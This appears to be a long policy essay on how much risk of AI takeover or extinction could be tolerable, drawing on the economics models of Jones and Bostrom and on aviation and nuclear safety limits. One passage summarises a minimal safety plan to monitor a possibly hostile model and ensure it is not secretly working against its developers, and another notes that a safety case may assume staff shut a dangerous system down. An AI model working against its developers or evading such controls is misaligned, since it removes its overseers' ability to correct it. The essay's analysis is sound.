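Very small probabilities have a reliability problem of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe in *Probing the Improbable*. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it gives the probability only if its argument is sound. The argument might rest on a bad theory, leave something out of its model or contain a mistake in arithmetic. The full probability is:

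P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that disaster is very unlikely even if there is a flaw, again one in a thousand. Then:

P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if a better calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion.

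One in a thousand is a reasonable or even low estimate of how often papers have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals' papers do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman.

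The supernova argument that bounded the risk from the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps, so even small chances of error in each would add up. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the bound of 2 in a billion a year. In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

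Physicists have nonetheless quoted much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who studied the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself. (A claim that something is impossible, such as the physicist Hans Bethe's about igniting the atmosphere, depends on its argument in the same way.)

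Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings had a better answer in their work on black holes. They argued first that any black hole the collider made would quickly evaporate. Second, if black holes did not evaporate, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for the collider's to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Current physics suggests they could not do so. Third, if black holes were both stable and uncharged, any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases in which the earlier ones fail. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

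Critics object that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. They are right about estimates near the middle of the range, but when an estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. For the same reason, estimates close to 100 percent should be lowered, including Yudkowsky's.

For an estimate of ten percent, small doubts about the argument make little difference, and only large ones matter. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the case for a ten percent risk is worthless, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000:

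0.1 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0101

The risk falls only from ten percent to about one percent. Anyone whose estimate already allows for the chance of being wrong, as Hubinger's may, should not make this correction again.

### How low an estimate would have to fall

The formula also shows how confident a critic must be that the estimates are wrong before dismissing the comparison with other industries. The assumption most favourable to AI developers is that the risk is zero if the reasoning behind the ten percent estimate is wrong. The risk over a decade is then ten percent multiplied by the chance that the reasoning is right. To keep the risk within a given limit, that chance must be no higher than the value in the last column.

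| Limit | Equivalent over ten years | Highest chance that the ten percent estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| HSE's level for broadly acceptable risks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Russell's looser limit for extinction | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Kent's limit | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Someone who is 99 percent sure that the pessimists are wrong could consistently say that AI is within HSE's upper limit. A well-informed person might hold that view, because the forecasters have been able to prove so little to one another. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction is also below the limit. Whether AI falls within limits on individual risk therefore depends on whose judgement one trusts.

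Comparisons with limits designed for a risk to everyone are much easier to defend. A critic who says the risk is within Russell's looser limit must be sure enough to put their own chance of being wrong at no more than one in a million. Price's proposed limit leads to the same kind of requirement. As a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, he suggests one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per airline flight. He asks whether people who dismiss the danger have honestly estimated their own chance of error. On a question that divides leading researchers, nobody has good grounds for putting that chance as low as one in a million. The estimates are therefore too unreliable to justify quoting an exact ratio, such as Russell's "100,000 to a million times", but their unreliability does little to show that the risk is within a limit of this kind.

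### Who has to prove what

Price argues that the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the danger. He compares this to criminal trials, where the prosecution bears the burden because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. Ignoring a real risk of extinction would do far more harm than worrying about an imaginary one.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say that a restriction needs stronger justification if it addresses harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. They would rather governments invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids defend against cyberattacks and by screening orders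 for synthetic DNA.

These positions are compatible for cheap measures such as better defences, which would be worthwhile even if the risk of takeover were zero, so nobody has to settle the probability first. The positions conflict when a company wants to build a system that might be able to take over. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's tests does little to justify building it, because the test fits misuse, where a criminal uses the product to do harm, whereas in a takeover the company's own system would cause the harm.

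Their doubts about probabilities also apply to their own predictions. In the 2024 essay, they wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. As one reader commented, if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a way to make the numbers less arbitrary. Developers would set out each path from a hazard to a harm and ask experts whose calibration has been tested to estimate every step. Independent specialists would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a limit chosen in advance. Touzet and colleagues also want guarantees against the worst outcomes that do not rest on probabilities. Every industry they studied uses such guarantees in some form, but today's AI models are too opaque to allow them.

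Until somebody can provide such guarantees, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company must show that its system is safe enough, it has to stop because it can't show this. If the government must first show that the system is too dangerous, it can't do that either and has to let the company continue.

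## The view that tolerable risk depends on the benefits and the alternative

A company that can't show that its system is safe may still argue that the risk is worth taking. It can claim that the benefits of advanced AI, such as cures for diseases, outweigh even a large chance of catastrophe. Or it can claim that if it stopped, a less careful rival would build the same system. People often make both arguments together, but they rest on different assumptions and partly weaken each other.

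### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the 1 percent for illustration. He chose 10 percent, five times America's long-run average growth rate, as a generous assumption about AI's benefits.

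The value of growth depends on the utility function, which converts a person's consumption, *c*, into well-being:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* if γ = 1

Death counts as zero well-being, and the constant *ū* is large enough to make life better than death. γ measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, well-being never exceeds *ū*, even with infinite consumption.

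Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as:

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) ≤ *g* ÷ δ

Here *u*′(*c*) is the well-being that one more unit of consumption adds, so the left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth rate divided by the yearly chance of extinction, which in this case is 10. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the left side starts at about 6. Society should therefore switch the AI on and keep it on until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

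With γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the risk stops being worth taking. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the accepted risk is 2 percent.

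The one-in-three figure depends on the yearly risk and on wealth. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side of the condition is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. With γ = 2, the highest yearly risk that meets the condition is 1.7 percent for someone with average American consumption, 4 percent for someone with half as much, and 0.8 percent for someone with twice as much.

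Evidence on risk aversion doesn't settle which answer is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values of the risk-aversion parameter γ from 0.7 to 2, which comfortably includes the reasonable estimates from economic data. Its result is far stricter than Jones's. According to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, the paper puts the acceptable risk below 1 in 100,000 if people are as averse to risk as research suggests.

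### Longer lives

In Jones's second model the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI, which is closer to how a takeover might happen. Society should go ahead if the chance of extinction is below this limit:

1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being with AI if all goes well)

Both quantities add up the well-being of everyone alive, now and in the future, with later years counting for less. Jones calculated the limit for different benefits:

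| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would add little to well-being. An average American's well-being is already 6 out of a possible 7, so people who expected to stay at 6 forever would accept at most a one in seven chance of death to reach 7. The economy would also grow without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

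Extra years of life have no such ceiling. Jones assumes that AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, Hubinger's ten percent estimate is twice the acceptable risk if AI brings only fast growth, but about a third of the acceptable risk if AI also doubles lifespans. The case for accepting such a risk therefore rests mainly on a medical forecast. Nobody has a track record of predicting doubled lifespans, so the objection that takeover estimates are guesswork applies to this forecast too.

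Jones also tested what happens if later years count for more. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, and it approaches zero as the discount on the future disappears. If AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure depends heavily on his discount rate, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times the future without it. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

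In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. Parfit and Kent both thought extinction much worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, so neither could accept the model's figures unadjusted.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

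In 2013, Nick Bostrom argued for giving existential risk priority because of the future lives at stake. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) leaves those lives out and reaches a very different result. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die.

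His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful AI kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of extinction, *x*, satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

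If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

In reality a developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

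If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 10 percent, the best choice is to launch at once.

These waits are short partly because of a simplification. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of humanity, so his rate is about three times too high for the years just ahead. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, his formula gives a wait of about 4.2 years for a starting risk of 10 percent. Somebody who shares all of Bostrom's values could therefore favour a substantial delay.

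A fuller version discounts the future by 3 percent a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and includes some aversion to gambling with years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, with the risk that remains at launch in brackets:

| Starting risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
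| 5% | None (5%) | None (5%) | 4 months (3.9%) |
| 20% | 4 days (20%) | 1.1 years (17.9%) | 2.3 years (4.1%) |
| 50% | 4.4 years (47.9%) | 8.4 years (20.6%) | 3.6 years (4.2%) |
| 80% | 31.7 years (58.1%) | 12.5 years (21.4%) | 4.2 years (4.2%) |

The aversion to gambling is mild. Without discounting, a person with this attitude would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. One reader told him they would accept 1 percent and seriously consider 20 percent. Häggström conceded that his evidence was anecdotal, but replied that people should at least be asked first.

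Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a complete system they can test. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing before wide release, usually for months or a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to military programmes or less cooperative countries.

Bostrom's limits apply to extinction, not takeover. He notes that on his assumptions, the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100 percent, because people might survive one. His model counts only the length and quality of lives, so losing human control doesn't matter in itself.

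### Whether future people count

Bostrom says he considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed without having to defend it as his own view.

Counting future people reverses the result. On Bostrom's 2013 estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save at least 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. At the present rate, it would take 1.6 million years for that many people to die. Thorstad's much more pessimistic assumption of a 20 percent risk of extinction every century leaves about 50 billion future lives at stake. A one-point cut would then save 500 million lives in expectation, which still justifies a delay of about eight years.

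A large risk from AI can be worth taking, even for the sake of future people, if AI would protect them from other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. It is best to launch once another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than the chance of extinction from other dangers that year. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch when the AI risk is down to about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

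### Aaronson's two percent

People may accept a risk from AI for the sake of knowledge, not only for longer or richer lives. Scott Aaronson said he might accept a two percent risk of existential catastrophe in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. He called this limit his "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI.

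Some readers took this for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was not, but then gave a forecast of about the same size. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at least as high. He favoured continuing with "extreme caution". In *On being wrong about AI* he joked about his method, which was to take the geometric mean of what two groups of friends would consider sane:

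√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

So the risk he expected was about the highest he would accept for the answers alone. If he adopted Hubinger's estimate, the risk would be five times his limit, and he would need another benefit to justify it. His bargain is also more generous than the real one, because it guarantees the answers if humanity survives, while an AI developer can offer only a chance of them.

### If somebody else will build it

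Jones and Bostrom compare launching an AI with holding it back, as if one decision-maker could choose for everyone. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". A single company can decide only its own actions, and its rivals may continue even if it stops.

Suppose a careful company would build a system with a 20 percent risk of takeover, while its less careful rival would build one with a 50 percent risk. If the careful company stops, the remaining risk is 50 percent multiplied by the chance that the rival goes ahead. Stopping is therefore safer only if that chance is below 40 percent. A company that is nearly sure its rival will continue can conclude that building a dangerous system is safer than stopping.

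Minimal safety plans start from this situation. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagines a company that expects to have AI able to replace its best researchers by 2027 and won't accept more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, sets two minimum conditions. The model must be impossible to steal and unable to copy itself elsewhere, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its developers. To meet the second condition, he wants developers to keep the model's written reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and have controls that work even if the model is hostile. The company could then use this AI to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in less than a year and make the next system safe.

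Such plans make little sense if disaster is certain. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, thinks people have a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the effort to prevent it hardly grows. If he is right, modest measures could determine whether AI takes over. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk fall from 75 percent with almost no safety effort to 7 percent with a great deal, which also implies that partial measures would substantially reduce the risk.

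However, the argument from rivals weakens the argument from benefits. If a rival will build the system anyway, most of the cures and growth will arrive regardless. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice can count making the system safer, or perhaps making it arrive sooner, as a reason to build, but it can't also count the whole benefit of AI.

### Whether the plans make the risk look normal

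A detailed plan for a company that won't wait more than three months may lead readers to take the company's impatience for granted. A ten percent risk can also start to seem modest to researchers who regularly argue with people who think the risk is much higher.

One reader of Hobbhahn's post raised a version of this objection, arguing that the plan assumes governments won't react in time and so leaves out work that might make them react, such as demonstrating dangerous abilities to senior officials. Häggström similarly fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper as a guide and that it will encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead at Anthropic. The LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept the risk now and promise to draw a line later can keep postponing that line forever.

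Hobbhahn writes that his suggestions are not "anywhere near sufficient", and compares his plan to asking whether a new car could at least have brakes, before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags. He says a better plan would state how much risk the developer is willing to take. He also wants a company's leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then to look for it. Bostrom likewise writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Neither has called the risk acceptable, but a company could still cite such work as if they had.

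A more concrete danger is that developers use each improvement in safety to launch sooner. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers will accept larger gambles than humanity should. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year, and a discovery cuts the starting risk from 50 to 20 percent. In Bostrom's table, the best wait then shrinks from 8.4 years to 1.1, so the risk at launch falls only from 20.6 to 17.9 percent. A fixed risk threshold would prevent most of this. If nobody could launch until the risk was below 1 percent, the discovery would bring the launch forward but keep the risk at launch below that limit.

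### The ALARP test

Under British safety law, whether a safety measure is worth taking is a separate question from whether the activity may go on at all. Arguments about AI often merge the two. Suppose a chemical plant exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100, and a new valve would reduce that to 1 in 1,000. The operator must fit the valve unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But 1 in 1,000 is still ten times HSE's upper limit for the public, so the plant should stay shut until the operator reduces the risk further, unless there are exceptional reasons to run it.

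A minimal safety plan is like the valve. Hobbhahn and Greenblatt can be right that developers should adopt such measures even if Russell is right that developers should not build the system with them in place. Greenblatt's 7 percent estimate of takeover risk under his most ambitious plan is also far above the limit. If takeover killed everyone and the risk were spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk of death would be about 70 times what HSE tolerates for a member of the public.

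The argument from benefits is weak under these rules because HSE generally disregards benefits once a risk is intolerable. Its defenders would have to claim that ending ageing is an exceptional reason to accept the risk. Bostrom's trade-off also fits poorly into ALARP, which weighs safety against money, time and trouble. In his model, more safety means losing other people's lives, and a rule that favours safety by up to ten to one is hard to justify when there are lives on both sides.

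A chemical company can't justify keeping an intolerable plant open by arguing that a rival's plant is worse, because HSE can close both. No regulator can close every AI developer in the world, so the argument from rivals has some force for AI that it lacks in other industries. It would lose that force if governments created a regulator with that power.

### Gambling more than once

*On extinction risk over time and AI* also argues more generally against ever accepting a risk of extinction. If people accept one such gamble because the benefits are large, they will accept the next for the same reason, and a long enough series makes extinction almost certain. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving is (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 83 million. The post concludes that people must refuse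 now, since they can always put off refusing.

The arithmetic is right only if the risks stay about the same size. If the first gamble carries a 10 percent risk and each later gamble carries a tenth of the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 89 percent, however many there are. The post allows two exceptions: AI might reduce other extinction risks by more than it adds, or refusing the gamble might lead to something worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

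A commenter on the post replied that a successful AI would differ from other gambles because it would bring lasting safety, with no further gambles. Whether it would do so depends on what the first safe system does. Under Hobbhahn's plan, that system's main task is to help build a more powerful successor, which is a second gamble, though perhaps a smaller one. An AI that could end the gambles would itself hold enormous power, because it would have to either make all later systems safe, including those of other developers, or prevent people from building dangerous ones.

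The same commenter considered the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future, and favoured working towards a global pause of at least several decades. If other dangers carry only a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction a year, Binder's calculation gives a much stricter threshold, under which humanity should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 in 10,000.

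### Is the race a fact or a choice?

A company acting alone can do little to change the race. Bostrom thinks that a company with a lead could use it to pause for extra safety work without much danger of side effects, but that present leads last only a few months, after which a rival catches up and the pause ends.

Collectively, the developers can choose whether to race. If every developer would rather stop as long as the others do too, a race and a joint halt are both stable, and which one happens depends on what the developers expect of one another. If some would rather win than stop even when the others have stopped, only enforcement can end the race. Russell reports that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but fear that their investors would remove them. This suggests that the executives are in the first situation and that investors are the obstacle.

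Governments can change those expectations. The reader who criticised Hobbhahn's plan pointed out that the American government sometimes changes course very quickly, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which analysts keep insisting that China would exploit any American slowdown. The president proposes joint regulation anyway, and China agrees because its leaders have similar fears. The scenario's creators tried hard to make China's response believable but simply assumed a wise American president. Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, doesn't expect it to happen.

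The prediction that nobody will stop is also partly self-fulfilling, because when a company continues on the expectation that its rivals will, it gives them the same reason to continue. The argument from rivals is therefore most convincing from a company that publicly supports binding limits on everyone, including itself, and would stop if they came into force. A company that makes the argument while opposing such limits helps create the situation it uses as an excuse.

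## What aviation and nuclear regulators require

Binding limits on AI developers would need a numerical threshold, and people who propose one usually take it from aviation or nuclear power. But Russell and Tegmark give different figures for reactors, and the paper that introduced the Compton constant gives an aircraft limit ten thousand times looser than the one-in-a-billion limit that Koessler and colleagues cite. The regulators' own documents resolve most of these disagreements.

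### Where one in a billion comes from

The American and European rules for large aircraft both require that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause one. Neither gives the figure of one in a billion. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

The number appears only in guidance on how a manufacturer can show that a design complies. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, takes "extremely improbable" to mean an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Manufacturers may propose other methods, and the FAA can accept a calculated result up to about three times higher. The limit loosens as the consequences become milder:

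| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

British regulators developed this scheme for Concorde in the 1960s and then extended it to other aircraft. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives the reasoning behind the strictest limit:

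1. Aircraft had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. In a new design, systems should therefore cause no more than one serious accident per ten million hours.
3. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total.

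10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA says that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed an aircraft has a hundred such failure conditions. If all hundred are exactly at the limit, the aircraft's systems will cause a serious accident once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the rate people usually quote. An aircraft with three hundred could meet the limit for each and still miss the original target. The calculation also excludes nine tenths of the accidents it started from, because the aircraft's systems did not cause them. The FAA therefore warns that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

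In his debate with Tegmark, Ball said that aviation regulators ask about a plane's parts rather than whether it will crash. The way regulators set their limits partly supports him, since they gave up on checking the total risk for each aircraft. But they derived the limit for each failure condition from a total risk they considered acceptable. Nobody has yet agreed on a comparable total for AI.

### How safe flying has become

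Airlines now have fewer serious accidents from all causes than this derivation allowed for systems alone. Huw Price used round figures of 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year. If the average flight lasts two hours, airlines fly about 73 million hours a year, so three accidents a year is about one in 24 million hours. At the old rate there would be 73 serious accidents a year, and the target for systems alone would allow about seven. Even a year with six accidents from all causes would be within that target.

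The FAA's progress report *Aviation Safety* (2023) gives deaths on American airlines per 100 million people on board. From 2018 to 2022 the yearly rate was between 0 and 1.4, while the agency's target fell from 6.2 to 5.2. One accident can exceed a year's target. For the year to September 2025 the FAA aimed to stay below 4.4, or roughly 40 deaths, but in January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the airliner and three on the helicopter. The limit of one in a billion does not apply to such collisions because it covers failures of an aircraft's own systems.

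General aviation, which includes private flying, is far more dangerous than airline flying. The *McSpadden Report*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), counts 186 fatal accidents in 2023, or 0.65 per 100,000 flight hours. That rate is about 160 times the worldwide airline rate calculated above.

### Rules without a probability

A calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also generally prohibits designs in which the failure of one part could cause a crash, however reliable that part is.

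The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis because the success of an evacuation depends on so many circumstances that nobody can calculate its chances. The agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

Complex software raises a similar problem because it has too many possible states to test them all. Manufacturers can instead follow a process called development assurance, in which they write down what the system must do, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the system meets them. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse effects. It reduces the number of mistakes but does not show how likely it is that any remain.

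Aviation regulators already deal with risks they can't calculate by imposing other requirements, such as development assurance. This weakens the objection that aviation safety standards are useless for AI because nobody can calculate the chance of a takeover. However, development assurance depends on engineers being able to state what the system should do and trace how the design achieves it, which developers of current AI models can't do.

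### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

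Boeing had classed an unintended activation of the software in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rules allow a single failure to cause a major failure condition, and they limit its probability to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, compared with 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one.

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, the fleet had made roughly half a million flights. If these averaged two to three hours, the two crashes amount to between one and two per million flight hours. That rate is more than a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure, but well within the limit for a major one. Boeing could therefore have estimated the sensor's failure rate correctly, but it misjudged how pilots would respond to a failure.

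The FAA tolerated far more risk from the Boeing 737 MAX than its guidance suggests. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that about fifteen more would follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody changed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, so the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. But the guidance still says that calculating the probability of crew errors is not feasible. Manufacturers must consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew responds correctly. An AI developer's safety case would have the same weakness if it assumed staff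 would notice a dangerous system and shut it down in time.

### The American safety goals for reactors

American nuclear regulation began without a numerical limit on the risk of an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, after investigators of the Three Mile Island accident urged it to explain how safe a reactor should be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, the policy statement containing the goals has not changed since 1986.

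Under the goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that an average person within a mile of the site faces from all other accidents. The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer that people within ten miles face from all other causes. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for certain new reactors turns these percentages into yearly limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

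Both measure the risk to an individual, so the numerical goal is the same for a reactor near a large town as for one near a village, although other rules favour sites with fewer people nearby.

Checking these goals directly requires estimating how radiation would spread and whom it would reach, so for everyday decisions the NRC uses two figures about the reactor itself. Core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of severe damage to the fuel, should be below 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of a large early release, which could kill people nearby before they could evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000. A plant that just meets the first limit also meets the second if no more than one in ten core-damage accidents leads to such a release.

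The 1986 statement also proposed that a large release of radioactive material, early or not, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Behrens and Özcan quote this figure. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large" and concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The commissioners let them stop in 1993. The NRC still considers large releases when it reviews new reactors, but for operating reactors it uses the limit of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases.

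### Benchmarks rather than legal limits

A plant does not have to meet any of these figures to keep its licence. In *SECY-89-102*, a memo to NRC staff, Chilk (1990) explained that the commissioners had wanted to define an acceptable level of risk from nuclear power. The memo called the core damage figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" but told staff not to impose such figures as requirements. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001), the NRC's senior manager, noted that the 1986 policy was not a regulation. He proposed an updated version that would have included the limits for core damage and large early releases, but the commissioners rejected it.

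The benchmarks affect NRC decisions. If a plant exceeds either benchmark and its owner wants to change how it works, the NRC expects the change to reduce the risk or leave it the same. Staff also use core damage frequency to judge whether a new safety requirement would improve safety enough to justify its cost. But a plant would not have to close solely because its estimated core damage frequency was 2 in 10,000. HSE's upper limits are stricter in this respect.

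New reactors are expected to be safer, but their official limit for core damage is no stricter. American electricity companies proposed a target of 1 in 100,000 a year for future reactors, ten times stricter than the existing benchmark. The NRC's commissioners praised the target in 1990 but declined to require it. Designers have gone further than the NRC asked, and the estimated risks for new designs are at least ten times lower than for current reactors.

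### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules so that companies could build reactors faster. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC, in response, wanted to drop the principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. American regulators have used ALARA, which closely resembles Britain's ALARP, for fifty years alongside fixed limits on radiation doses.

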